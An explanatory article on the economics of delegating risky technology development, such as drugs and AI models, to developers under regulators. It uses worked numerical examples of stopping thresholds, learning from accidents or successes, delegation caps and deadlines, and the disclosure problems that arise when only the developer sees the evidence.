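# Delegating risky technology development: how contracts, limits and disclosure rules trade exploration against safety

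## What is delegated, and why do regulator and developer disagree?

A principal–agent problem arises when one party, the principal, leaves a task to another, the agent, who has different interests and knows things the principal does not. Textbook examples are shareholders and managers, or insurers and drivers. The problem is more serious with risky technology because much of the damage from a bad decision falls on people who had no part in it. The principal is usually a regulator acting for society, but it can also be a funder or a legislature. The agent is the developer, the company or laboratory that does the work and decides when to stop.

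Medicines are a familiar example. In the United States, a drug company tests a new compound in the laboratory and in animals, and then in people. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator, reviews the results. According to the FDA's *Development & Approval Process*, its drug centre does limited research but does not test the drugs itself. The FDA therefore decides whether to approve a drug using evidence that the company produced.

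The developer of a large AI model is in a similar position to the drug company. Its staff decide how large a model to train and which dangerous abilities to test for. They also decide whether to release the model to a few outside testers, to paying customers, or to everyone by publishing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone can use to run it). Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, cite an example of the cautious option. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model meant to find risks before any wider deployment.

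### Some vocabulary

The *technology level* measures how far development or deployment has gone. For a drug, it might be the number of people who have taken it; for an AI model, it might be the computing power used in training or the number of users. Most of the theory treats the level as irreversible, meaning that it can rise or stay the same but never fall. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2025), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, give several reasons. Nobody can unlearn how to build a bomb or a synthetic pathogen, networks and habit lock users in, and a company that has released a model's weights cannot take them back. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, make a weaker assumption, that each sector that has adopted the technology has some chance of being unable to abandon it after a disaster. They imagine schools that cannot get rid of chatbots even once it is clear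 that students learn less.

The assumption of irreversibility fits some cases badly, though. A company that runs an AI model only on its own servers can switch it off, and Guerreiro and colleagues assume in their main model that the developer can withdraw a release.

At each level or date, the developer makes a *stopping decision*, choosing whether to halt or continue. When the technology is irreversible, halting keeps both options open, because the developer can still continue later if the news is good but cannot undo a step it has already taken if the news is bad. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, call this advantage of waiting the option value of restraint.

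A party's *belief* is the probability it assigns to the technology being safe, and its *prior* is its belief before any evidence comes in. Most of the models assume that the technology is either safe or dangerous, that nobody knows which at the start, and that evidence raises or lowers beliefs. For example, a long stretch of work without an accident often raises them.

A *mechanism* is a rule, fixed in advance, that ties payments, permissions or limits to things the regulator can observe. "No more than 500 patients until we have seen the liver results" is a mechanism, and so is a tax on computing power. Many mechanisms need *commitment*, which is the regulator's ability to bind itself to a rule it may later want to change. Suppose a regulator threatens to shut out any company that misses a deadline, and a company misses it but has excellent results. The regulator will be tempted to waive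 the penalty, and if the company expects this, the threat will do little to make it meet the deadline.

In *information design*, one party influences another's actions by choosing what the other learns and when, which changes the other's beliefs instead of its payoffs. For example, a regulator might order one kind of test and not another, or release results in a single batch rather than as they arrive.

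### A worked example

Take a developer with a finished technology that it can either launch or shelve. If the technology is safe, the launch is worth 10 to society. If it is dangerous, the launch costs society 90. The developer gains 10 in the safe case too, but loses only 30 in the dangerous one. Shelving gives everyone zero. (It may look strange that the developer's gain equals society's whole gain. One way to picture it is a monopolist that charges customers exactly what the product is worth to them, as the developer does in the model of Guerreiro and colleagues.)

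If p is the believed probability that the technology is safe, society's expected payoff from a launch is 10p − 90(1 − p), or 100p − 90, which is zero at p = 0.9. The developer's is 10p − 30(1 − p), or 40p − 30, which is zero at p = 0.75. In general, the probability a party needs to break even is its possible loss divided by the sum of its possible gain and loss, which is 90/100 for society and 30/40 for the developer.

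| Belief that the technology is safe | Society's expected payoff from launching | Developer's expected payoff from launching |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −30 | −6 |
| 0.75 | −15 | 0 |
| 0.80 | −10 | +2 |
| 0.85 | −5 | +4 |
| 0.90 | 0 | +6 |
| 0.95 | +5 | +8 |

Suppose the regulator and the developer both start with a prior of 0.6. Neither wants to launch, so there is nothing to regulate yet. Above 0.9, both want to launch. They disagree only when the belief is between 0.75 and 0.9, where the developer wants to launch and society would prefer that it didn't.

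A developer in that range can have read the evidence correctly and be acting sensibly given its own stakes. Launches in the range are worst for society at 0.75, where the developer is indifferent about launching and society expects to lose 15.

### Why the developer has less to lose

The simplest reason for the gap between 90 and 30 is harm that falls on others. The maker of a dangerous product may lose sales, reputation and staff, but strangers bear the rest of the harm unless somebody makes the firm pay. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, an AI release imposes some expected harm on each of N households, and the developer suffers χ times that harm. The developer releases if the price users will pay exceeds χ times the harm. A planner looking after everybody would release only if that price exceeded (N + χ) times the harm. The two reach the same decision when the harm is very small or very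 large, but in a middle range the developer releases where the planner would not. If χ is zero, harm to outsiders never holds the developer back.

Acemoglu and Lensman reach a similar result for a whole economy, where firms that bear only part of the damage adopt a new technology too fast. These firms may also adopt it in the wrong places first. Their example is pervasive AI-made disinformation, which could be a disaster for democracy and still be profitable for social media platforms.

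Limited liability produces the same numbers because the developer is legally responsible for all the harm but cannot pay for it. A firm worth 30 that owes 90 loses only 30. A fine can make a rich firm pay for harm it had escaped paying for, but a firm worth 30 that already owes 90 loses nothing more if the fine is raised. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists this inability to pay among four considerations that decide whether society should rely on lawsuits after the harm or on safety rules before it. The other three are who knows more about the risk, the chance that nobody sues, and administrative costs.

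Competition can also make developers disagree with the regulator, even when every firm would bear the full loss from a disaster. Suppose two firms share a belief of 0.8 that a product is safe, and each loses 90 if either launches a dangerous one. One firm gains 10 from its own safe launch and the other gains 30. On its own, the firm with the smaller gain would stay out, since launching is worth 8 − 18 = −10 to it. But the other firm expects 24 − 18 = 6 and launches. The first firm now faces the risk of disaster even if it stays out, which is worth −18, so it launches too and expects −10. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove more generally that all the firms stop at the same level of belief, the one that the firm with the most to gain would have chosen alone. With 30 to gain and 90 to lose, that firm needs a belief of 90/120, which is 0.75 again. The threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain.

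Developers have some commercial reason to care about safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a supply chain in which companies build products on a provider's AI model and bear costs when it misbehaves. These companies will pay more for access to a safer model, so the provider earns something by investing in safety, and competition among the companies generally increases that investment. This is a good reason to use 30 rather than zero in the example, but a weaker reason to use 90, because customers pay for the safety that protects them, and bystanders who are not customers have no influence on the price.

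### What "less risk-averse" means here

Economists would describe the developer in the example as less risk-averse than society. The phrase is a little misleading because it refers to the shape of the payoffs, and the developer's directors may themselves be cautious.

In the example, the developer's payoff u is a function g of society's payoff v, where g leaves gains unchanged and divides losses by three: g(10) = 10, g(0) = 0 and g(−90) = −30. Because g is increasing, the two parties rank outcomes the same way when there is no uncertainty. Both prefer a safe launch to no launch, and no launch to a disaster. But g is also convex, meaning that its slope never falls as v rises (here it is one third for losses and one for gains). By Jensen's inequality, the average of g(v) over a gamble is therefore at least g applied to the average of v. If society would accept a gamble, its average v is at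 least zero, so the developer's average payoff is at least g(0) = 0 and the developer accepts it too. The developer also accepts some gambles that society would reject, such as the one at a belief of 0.8.

Koh and Sanguanmoo assume throughout that the developer's payoff is an increasing convex function of society's payoff. This covers uncompensated harm, capped liability, outsized rewards and their version of a race, as well as a taste for risk. It also implies that, with the same information and no taxes or subsidies, the developer continues at least as long as society would want.

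The assumption can fail. Suppose the developer captured only 2 of the 10 that a safe launch is worth, because imitators and users got the rest, and still lost 30 in a disaster. It would launch only if it believed the probability of safety was at least 30/32, about 0.94, and would shelve some technologies that society wants. In the original example, the developer takes too much risk because its share of the gains is larger than its share of the harms. Someone who thinks innovators receive far too little of the value they create can reasonably dispute that comparison, and with it this whole branch of theory.

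### Why the regulator can't just decide, or just ask

If the regulator knew what the developer knows, it could permit the launch at 0.9 and forbid it below that, but it usually knows less. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the developer sees everything the regulator sees, and may also see the results of extra tests or get the same results sooner. Much of this advantage comes from doing the work. Li (2026), in *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*, gives the example of a scientist whose promising microscope reading nobody else can interpret. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has argued that the best way to make an AI system safe is to release it gradually and learn along the way. To the extent that he is right, a regulator that forbids release also prevents some of the evidence from being gathered.

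A regulator that decides alone has only the prior of 0.6 and will refuse. If the developer's careful work has meanwhile raised its own belief to 0.95, the refusal forgoes a launch worth 5. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* treats the regulator's ignorance as the basic weakness of safety regulation, just as unpaid damages and missing lawsuits are the basic weakness of liability, and finds that using both together is generally better than using either alone. Koh and Sanguanmoo stress in the 2024 version of *Robust Technology Regulation* that, with new technologies, regulators often cannot even tell in advance what industry will learn, how quickly, or whether it will learn anything.

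The regulator can't simply rely on developers to report their beliefs, because some gain by exaggerating. Suppose it permits any launch for which the developer reports a belief of at least 0.9. A developer at 0.8 gains 2 by reporting 0.9 and nothing by telling the truth, so it reports 0.9, as does every other developer above 0.75. Now suppose that half of the developers who apply are really at 0.8 and half at 0.95. If the regulator approves them all, society loses an average of 2.5 per launch (half of −10 plus half of +5). The regulator does better to refuse everyone, including the honest developers at 0.95.

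Whether developers gain by sounding confident, though, depends on how the regulator or funder responds. Guerreiro and colleagues consider a tax that corrects for over-optimism by charging more to developers who expect little harm, which gives developers a reason to feign pessimism. The scientist in Li's model may also withhold good news. Once a finding shows that the project is promising, the company can motivate further work with a smaller bonus for success, so a scientist who expects this cut hides the finding and keeps working for the larger bonus.

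So the regulator tries to influence a decision it cannot competently make itself. It can grant or withhold permission to begin, pay the developer for stopping or for good results, and penalize it after harm occurs. It can also make approval depend on tests, require the developer to disclose what it finds, and set limits that apply regardless of what the developer believes.

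## How long should risky work continue while nothing goes wrong?

At a belief of 0.6, neither the developer nor the regulator in the worked example wants to launch, but the developer may still be able to learn from small tests. Suppose a dangerous technology causes accidents in these tests at a hazard rate of 0.5 a year, and a safe one never causes any. (A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet.) Economists call this a *bad-news process*. Each month without an accident makes the developer slightly more confident that the technology is safe.

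### What a clean record is worth

A dangerous technology with a constant hazard rate λ gets through t years without an accident with probability e^(−λt). By Bayes' rule, someone who starts from a prior p₀ and sees t quiet years ends up with the belief

p(t) = p₀ / [p₀ + (1 − p₀)e^(−λt)].

The odds on safety, p/(1 − p), start at 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and are multiplied by e^(0.5t) after t years. The developer's break-even belief of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3, twice the starting odds, which take 2 ln 2, or about 1.4 years, to reach. Society's break-even belief of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9, six times the starting odds, which take 2 ln 6, or about 3.6 years.

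Of 100 hypothetical technologies, 60 are safe and 40 are dangerous. After 1.4 years, 20 of the dangerous ones have had an accident, so 60 of the 80 with clean records, or 75%, are safe. After 3.6 years, fewer than 7 dangerous ones still have clean records, so 60 of about 67, or 90%, are safe. During the 2.2 years in between, launching would benefit the developer but leave society worse off.

All of this depends on the hazard rate, which nobody really knows for a new technology. If dangerous technologies caused accidents in tests at only 0.25 a year, both times would double. A regulator who assumed 0.25 would have a belief of only 0.79 after the same 3.6 quiet years that bring a developer who assumed 0.5 to 0.9, and neither would have made a mistake in the arithmetic. If the danger appears only among millions of users, the hazard rate in small tests is zero and the belief stays at 0.6 however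 long they go on. (A developer that picks its own tests may also pick ones that would rarely catch a dangerous technology.)

Safe technologies have accidents too. Suppose the hazard rates are 0.1 a year for a safe technology and 0.6 for a dangerous one. Each year without an accident raises the belief that the technology is safe by as much as before, because only the difference between the two rates matters. But an accident is six times as likely to come from a dangerous technology, so it divides the odds that the technology is safe by six. One accident therefore lowers a belief of 0.9 to 0.6, which cancels the effect of 3.6 years without accidents.

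### Launching is different from continuing to test

The break-even beliefs of 0.75 and 0.9 are correct for a choice between launching now and never launching. They leave out the option value of restraint, which matters when a launch is irreversible.

Go back to the version where safe technologies have no accidents, and suppose that the tests cost nothing, that an accident in them does no real harm, and that both parties discount the future at a rate r. If society plans to launch at date T unless an accident happens first, its expected payoff is

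e^(−rT) × [10 × 0.6 − 90 × 0.4e^(−λT)].

A little more waiting delays the gain of 10. It also delays the possible loss of 90, and may prevent it altogether, because a dangerous technology may have its accident in the meantime. The two effects balance when

p/(1 − p) = (90/10) × (r + λ)/r.

With r at 10 percent a year, the right-hand side is 54, so society should launch at a belief of about 0.98, after 7.2 years. The developer's ratio of loss to gain is 3, compared with 9 for society, so it launches at about 0.95, after 5.0 years. Waiting raises both thresholds a lot, but the developer still launches 2.2 years too early.

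But the early launch does much less damage than before. At the start, society's expected payoff is 2.4 with the best launch date and 1.8 with the developer's. If the developer launched at a threshold of 0.75, after 1.4 years, society would expect to lose about 10. So a developer with too little to lose may be tolerable as long as it is patient. A developer that fears a rival is impatient, as if it had a high discount rate. At r = 1 its threshold falls to 0.82, and as r rises further the threshold approaches 0.75 again.

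Keller and Rady (2015), in *Breakdowns*, study firms that try out a machine that may be unreliable and can stop using it. Their example is the lithium-ion battery, which is lighter than the nickel–cadmium kind. Airbus went back to nickel–cadmium for its A350 after lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing fires on Boeing's 787.

In the simplest version, a firm can use an old machine that costs s a year or a new one that costs nothing if it is good. If the new machine is bad, it breaks down at a rate of λ a year and each breakdown costs h, and on average this is more expensive than using the old machine. The firm can switch back at any time. Suppose s = 1, h = 8, λ = 0.5 and the discount rate r = 0.1, so that a bad machine costs 4 a year on average. If p is the probability the firm gives to the new machine being good, a firm that considered only current costs would use it when 4(1 −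 p) is less than 1, or when p is above 0.75.

But the firm can plan to use the new machine until it breaks down and then go back to the old one for good. If the machine is good, this plan costs nothing. If it is bad, the firm will at some point pay h once and s every year afterwards. Paying h once is equivalent to paying rh every year forever, and discounting for the random date of the breakdown multiplies the total by λ/(r + λ). The plan therefore costs the equivalent of (1 − p) × (rh + s) × λ/(r + λ) a year. It beats paying s a year as long as p is above the cut-off p*, given by

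1 − p* = (r + λ)s / [λ(rh + s)].

With these numbers, the cut-off p* is one third. A firm with a belief of 0.6 should start using the new machine, even though it expects to pay 1.6 a year at first instead of 1, because a breakdown will soon expose a bad machine and a good one will save money forever. Once the firm starts, it stops only if the machine breaks down, since each day without a breakdown raises its belief further above the cut-off.

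The same evidence can justify a trial at a belief of 0.6 but fall far short of justifying an irreversible launch. A regulator can therefore consistently permit the trial and forbid the launch.

The cut-off assumes that the firm pays for its own breakdowns. If it paid only a third of the breakdown cost of 8 and the public paid the rest, its cut-off would fall from 0.33 to about 0.05, and it would start trials that were very unlikely to be worth their total cost, including the public's share.

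Keller and Rady also find that *smooth pasting*, a condition economists use to calculate the cut-off in many stopping problems, fails here. The condition is that the graph of the value of continuing meets the graph of the value of stopping without a corner. Below a belief of one third, the firm's expected cost is a flat 1 a year, and above one third it is 1.5(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises, so the graph has a kink at the cut-off. Smooth pasting normally holds when a belief at the cut-off immediately moves into the region where the firm stops, but in a bad-news model the belief moves the other way while nothing goes wrong. Keller and Rady therefore find the cut-off by requiring only that the two graphs meet.

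### When silence is discouraging

In a *good-news process*, success arrives only if the project is good, so a long silence is a bad sign. The search for a drug that may not exist is like this. Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), in *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, combine the two cases. If a good project succeeds at a rate λ_G and a bad one has accidents at a rate λ_B, then for a single experimenter, while nothing happens, the belief in a good project changes at the rate

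dp/dt = −(λ_G − λ_B) × p(1 − p).

A period with no accidents or successes raises the belief that a project is good if bad projects cause accidents more often than good ones produce successes. It lowers that belief if successes are more frequent, and leaves it unchanged if the two rates are equal. The table uses the prior of 0.6 and a rate of 0.5 a year for whichever kind of news, accidents or successes, can arrive.

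| Years of silence | Belief under bad news | Belief under good news |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1.4 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 3.6 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

Under bad news, work continues until there is an accident, while under good news it continues until the researchers succeed or give up. Suppose, in the good-news case, that the work costs 1 a year and a success is worth 5 and ends the project. A year's work is then worth its cost only while 0.5 × 5 × p is at least 1, where p is the researchers' belief. They give up when p falls below 0.4, after about 1.6 years.

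This matters for regulation because a developer in a good-news process eventually stops by itself, though perhaps later than its funder would like. In a bad-news process, the developer's own beliefs never lead it to stop, so if it should stop before the first accident, someone else has to make it do so.

### Learning from other firms' accidents

When several firms share their results, each gets the benefit of the others' trials. If N firms cooperated in Keller and Rady's model, the cut-off would become

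1 − p* = (r + Nλ)s / [λ(rh + Ns)],

which for two firms with the numbers above gives a belief of 0.21 instead of 0.33. Firms that act separately do less than this, because each would rather let another firm find out whether the machine breaks. There is also an effect in the other direction. A firm may begin a trial that it would not have begun alone, because a clean record will persuade others to join in and produce more information. Keller and Rady find this encouragement effect whenever firms learn from breakdowns. It disappears when a single success settles the question, because the firm that succeeds already knows everything that the others could find out.

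Bonatti and Hörner (2016), in *Learning to Disagree in a Game of Experimentation*, instead assume that everybody sees breakdowns but nobody sees which other firms are using the risky technology. When there are no breakdowns, it is hard to tell whether the technology is safe or the other firms haven't started using it.

Each firm's best starting date depends on when the others start. A firm does better by waiting and watching if a rival is about to start, and by starting at once if the rival will wait a long time. With two firms and a belief in the middle range, there is no pair of fixed dates that neither firm would want to change, so each picks its date at random. In the example with s = 1 and h = 8, a lone firm with a belief of 0.6 would start immediately. Bonatti and Hörner's formulas imply that each of two such firms starts immediately with probability 0.4, waits about five months with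 probability 0.5, and otherwise picks a date in between. If more firms join, each tends to wait longer, and none is better off.

Bonatti and Hörner find that firms do better when they can see what the others are doing, because a firm that starts early and has no accidents encourages the rest. The effect reverses under good news, where firms learn from successes rather than accidents, because seeing work without a success discourages everyone. This supports keeping registers of who is using a risky technology as well as of what has gone wrong. The FDA's system for identifying medical devices, which Bonatti and Hörner mention, provides information on both.

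In both of these models, firms experiment too little because each bears the losses from its own breakdowns while everyone else learns from them for free. When firms share the harm, they can instead experiment too much. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two firms racing to deploy a technology that could ruin both. Suppose deployment is safe with probability 0.9 and disaster would cost each firm 90. Ignoring the cost of investment, a firm that counts its own expected loss in full will deploy for any prize above 10, while a planner who counts both firms' losses would require a prize above 20.

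### What a planner in full control would do

If one planner makes every decision and bears all the consequences, nothing is delegated, so any remaining caution must be a response to the risk itself.

Acemoglu and Lensman study an economy with many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may lead to a disaster, and the planner learns about this simply by waiting, because they assume that the disaster would arrive at the same rate however many sectors had adopted the technology. The planner is risk-neutral, so it cares only about averages. It adopts the technology in a sector once

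gain this year > (1 − p) × λ × η × loss from being stuck,

where 1 − p is the probability that there will be a disaster, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back afterwards. The loss is the present value of the damage plus the lost output from the old technology.

Since years without a disaster raise p and the new technology keeps improving, every sector eventually adopts it, starting with those where the potential damage is smallest. Adoption is slow but usually speeds up once the planner is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

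In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 percent chance of disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half the sectors using the new technology could not switch back, and the damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. If the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, against 2 percent for the old one, adoption is complete after about 40 years, and the probability of disaster has by then fallen to about 3 percent. If it grows by 3.8 percent, complete adoption takes almost 60 years.

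In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that grows faster should be adopted more slowly, but only if the damage it could do exceeds what it produces. They assume that damage grows with the technology's abilities, so faster growth also means a larger disaster. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit far in the future, so a delay gives up a smaller share of the total. When the potential damage is small, faster growth leads to faster adoption.

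Forty years is a long time for a technology like AI. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, notes that ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after its launch. He mainly objects to the assumption that society can learn about a technology's harms without using it. He calls this "lab learning" and thinks it works well for products such as drugs and buildings, but less well when the harm depends on how people respond. For instance, a short test of a social media algorithm may reveal no problems even if the algorithm changes people's behaviour once everybody uses it.

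Gans therefore considers two periods in which the planner chooses how widely to adopt AI. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of full adoption, so half adoption gives a chance of one half and no adoption gives none. Let b be the benefit from full adoption, d the gross damage if AI is harmful, and δ the weight on the second period. If the planner can withdraw the technology, it should adopt fully at once when

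1 − p < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb).

The payoffs in the worked example correspond to b = 10 and d = 100. With δ = 0.9, the planner should adopt the technology if it believes the probability that it is safe is above about 0.83. Without learning, the threshold would be 0.9. Between these two thresholds, the planner accepts an expected loss in the first period to learn whether the technology is safe.

If the planner cannot withdraw the technology, solving the same problem gives a more cautious answer. It should adopt nothing below a belief of about 0.88 and everything above about 0.945. Between the two it should adopt part of the way, and at 0.9 the best share is exactly half. (The formulas printed in the January 2024 version give somewhat different numbers. One has a sign error that its own proof contradicts, and another leaves out the comparison between partial adoption and none.)

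Gans's planner sometimes moves faster in order to learn, while Acemoglu and Lensman's moves slowly because it learns over time anyway. Neither assumption is right in general, because some dangers of an AI model show up in laboratory tests and others only in use. Koh and Sanguanmoo's work on speed limits allows for learning from both time and deployment. If only use can reveal a harm, a pause without testing delays the benefits and provides no information about the harm. Rapid deployment takes an unnecessary risk when a laboratory could have found the harm more safely.

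In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) leaves out learning and considers a planner who already knows the risk and decides how much of it to accept in return for economic growth. In his simplest model, each year of AI use raises consumption per person by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction. Jones calls such risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to see which assumptions matter.

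The planner should continue as long as

annual risk × value of a year of life ≤ annual growth,

with the value of life measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so the value is about 6. The left-hand side starts at 6 percent, below the 10 percent growth, and AI use begins. But as people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, and the planner stops when the value reaches 10.

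How long the planner continues depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption declines. Under logarithmic utility, a standard assumption, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The planner then continues for 40 years, consumption rises 55-fold, and the total chance of extinction is about one in three. With a somewhat more curved utility function (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2), wellbeing has an upper limit however rich people become. In that case the planner stops after four and a half years, having accepted a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the left-hand side starts at 12 percent and the planner never begins under either utility function.

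That last result shows how much Jones's planner could gain from learning about the risk, which Jones leaves out. With logarithmic utility, the planner would use AI for 40 years if the risk is 1 percent but not at all if it is 2 percent, so a long delay to find out which is right could be justified.

Jones also finds that the planner accepts much more risk if AI saves lives. In a version with a one-off risk of extinction and a coefficient of 2, the planner accepts a risk of up to 4.9 percent for 10 percent annual growth. Even infinite consumption raises the limit only to 7.1 percent. If AI delivers the 10 percent growth and also halves the ordinary death rate, the limit rises to 29 percent, because longer lives, unlike extra consumption, don't lose their value as people get richer. The calculation treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent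 of people. Jones acknowledges that many people would reject this, and someone who does should accept less risk than these limits allow.

The planner may also be able to pay to make the technology safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on this would be justified in most of the scenarios it considers, even if the planner gave no weight to future generations.

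## How much freedom should be delegated when payments are ruled out?

Unlike a planner who makes every decision, a regulator that relies on a developer's knowledge needs the developer's cooperation but often can't pay for it. Drug regulators don't pay companies to drop dangerous drugs, and research councils rarely offer scientists a bonus for giving up on a project. These principals can only decide which choices to allow the company or scientist.

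Bengt Holmström's *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984) began the formal study of this problem. The principal picks a set of permitted actions, and the agent, who knows more, takes the one it prefers. If the principal instead asked the agent for a report and promised a particular decision for each possible answer, the agent would still be choosing from a set of permitted decisions, because it would give whichever answer led to the decision it wanted.

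Suppose a regulator must decide how many people may use a new product. The best number for society is between 0 and 100,000, and every number in that range is equally likely. The developer knows the best number but always wants 20,000 more. The regulator's loss is the square of the difference, in thousands of people, between the actual number and the best one.

If the developer can choose any number, the loss is always 20², or 400. If the regulator fixes the number at 50,000, the average loss is 833. With a cap of 80,000, the developer chooses the number it prefers when the best number is below 60,000 and chooses the cap otherwise. The average loss is 293.

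The best cap is 80,000 because the developer reaches it only when the best number is between 60,000 and 100,000, and the middle of that range is 80,000. The regulator needs no minimum, since the developer never wants too few users. When the developer's bias is stronger, the best cap is lower. If the developer wanted 40,000 too many users, the best cap would be 60,000. If it wanted 50,000 too many, the best cap would be 50,000 and the developer would always choose it, so the regulator might as well fix the number.

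The regulator cannot set a cap when the decision is yes or no. In the worked example, with developers at 0.8 and 0.95, it can only forbid all launches or allow them all, and allowing them is better only if more than two thirds of the developers are at 0.95. The regulator has more options when it can also limit how long the work goes on.

### A deadline that success can extend

Guo (2016), in *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation*, studies a principal who lets an agent experiment but cannot pay it. The agent divides its time between a safe task with a known payoff and a risky project that may be good or bad. A good project produces successes at random, at a constant rate λ. In the simplest version, a bad one produces none. Both parties can see how the agent spends its time and whether it succeeds, but only the agent knows its prior belief that the project is good.

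Suppose the principal is a research funder and the agent is a researcher. The safe task is worth 1 a year to each of them. A good project succeeds 0.5 times a year on average for as long as the work continues. Each success is worth 4 to the funder and 8 to the researcher, who also gets career benefits from it. If they knew whether the project was good or bad, both would want to continue a good one forever and stop a bad one.

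While they are unsure, they disagree about how long to try. Let η be the net benefit of working on a good project, as a multiple of what the safe task pays. It is 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1 for the funder and 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 3 for the researcher. Each party would stop when its belief that the project is good falls to

p* = r / [r + (λ + r)η],

where r is the discount rate. With r at 10 percent a year, the cut-off is 1/7 for the funder and 1/19 for the researcher. Starting from a prior of 0.6, the funder would stop after 4.4 years without a success and the researcher after 6.6. The researcher wants 2.2 more years than the funder from any prior at which both would start.

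The funder would like to give more time to researchers with higher priors, but a pessimistic researcher would then pretend to be optimistic. Guo shows that any plan, however complicated, affects the two parties only through two numbers. One is the discounted amount of work the project will receive if it is good, w₁, and the other is the amount it will receive if it is bad, w₀. For a researcher with prior θ, the gain over doing the safe task is proportional to

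θηw₁ − (1 − θ)w₀.

The researcher's choices therefore depend only on η multiplied by the odds θ/(1 − θ). A researcher with an η of 3 and a prior of 0.5 (odds of 1) makes the same choices as a funder with an η of 1 and a prior of 0.75 (odds of 3). The funder can't tell from those choices whether the researcher has good information or just likes the project.

In this form, the problem is one of static delegation, and the solution is again a cap. The funder sets a deadline, lets the researcher stop at any time before it, and ends the project if it has not succeeded by then. If the researcher's prior is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best deadline in the example is 5.8 years.

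| Researcher's prior | Years until the funder would stop | Years until the researcher would stop | Years until work stops under the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.40 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.60 | 4.4 | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| 0.75 | 5.8 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| 0.90 | 8.0 | 10.2 | 5.8 |

Researchers with priors below 0.5 have complete freedom and work for longer than the funder would like. The funder could stop them sooner only with a shorter deadline, which would also cut off the researchers with the best projects. Researchers with priors above 0.75 have to stop earlier than even the funder would like. The deadline of 5.8 years is how long the funder would try a project with a prior of 0.75, the average among researchers who reach the deadline.

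In this example, a single success proves that the project is good, so the deadline disappears. If bad projects sometimes succeed too, each success only extends the deadline. For example, if good projects succeed 0.6 times a year and bad ones 0.1 times, a success multiplies the odds that the project is good by six, and the researcher gets another 3.6 years. The funder can apply the rule without asking for any reports. It starts from the prior of the researcher for whom the deadline is just right (0.5 in the example), updates that prior with the public results, and ends the project when the updated belief falls to the researcher's own cut-off. The adaptive sandbox, a later proposal for technology regulation, is also a cap that moves with public evidence.

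Guo proves that the funder cannot do better with any other plan, such as making the researcher slow down after a success, provided that

η_A / (η_A − η_P) ≥ 3θ − 1 − θ(1 − θ) f′(θ)/f(θ)

for every prior θ up to the one for which the deadline is just right. Here A is the agent, P is the principal, and f is the density of the agent's possible priors. In the example the left-hand side is 1.5 and the right-hand side is never above 0.5. The condition can fail if higher priors quickly become rare, especially when the agent is much keener than the principal.

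The rule is also time-consistent, so the funder never has a reason to abandon it. After five years without a success, researchers with priors below 0.4 have already stopped. The rest have an average prior of 0.7, for which the funder would want 5.3 years of work, so it has no reason to step in yet. At 5.8 years the funder wants the work to stop, which is what the rule requires. The funder learns which researchers were pessimistic only when they quit, too late to recover the wasted years.

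### When the evidence is accidents

When the developer is learning from accidents, the regulator needs to set a minimum testing period rather than a maximum, because the danger is that the developer will stop testing and launch too early.

In the bad-news example, a developer with a prior of 0.6 would launch after 5.0 years of testing, while society would prefer 7.2. If only the developer knows its prior, and that prior is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best minimum testing period is 5.8 years. This is the same as the funder's deadline because the two examples have the same rates and the same threefold gap in stakes. As with the deadline, the rule restrains only the most confident developers. Those with priors above 0.5 launch as soon as the period ends, and the others choose to keep testing.

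But this rule is not time-consistent. A developer with a prior of 0.4 will apply to launch after 6.6 years, and the date of its application reveals its prior. The regulator would then like to make the developer wait until 8.8 years have passed, and still can, because the launch hasn't happened. A developer that expects this will apply earlier to look more confident, so the regulator will no longer learn much from the date.

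Guo finds the same asymmetry for experiments. The principal needs commitment only if the agent wants to stop too soon, not if it wants to experiment for too long. So a regulator that can't bind itself is worse placed to hold back a launch than to end a research project.

### When the developer learns in private

In Guo's model everyone sees the results. In *Delegating learning*, Escobar and Zhang (2021) assume instead that the agent starts out knowing no more than the principal but is then the only one to see the results. Their examples are a manager who investigates a possible takeover for the board and a drug company that runs trials for the FDA.

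The principal decides when to invest (here, when to allow a launch) and cannot reverse the decision. While the principal waits, the agent may receive proof that the project is good or bad. Both would cancel a bad project, but if no proof has arrived, the agent would rather go ahead and the principal would rather wait.

If the regulator approved a launch as soon as the developer reported proof of safety, the developer would report it on the first day. The regulator therefore has to delay the launch even after a report of good news, and shorten the delay as testing goes on. In an example from Escobar and Zhang, good news today leads to investment five days later, and good news tomorrow leads to investment four and a half days later. Another day of learning then delays investment by half a day instead of a full day.

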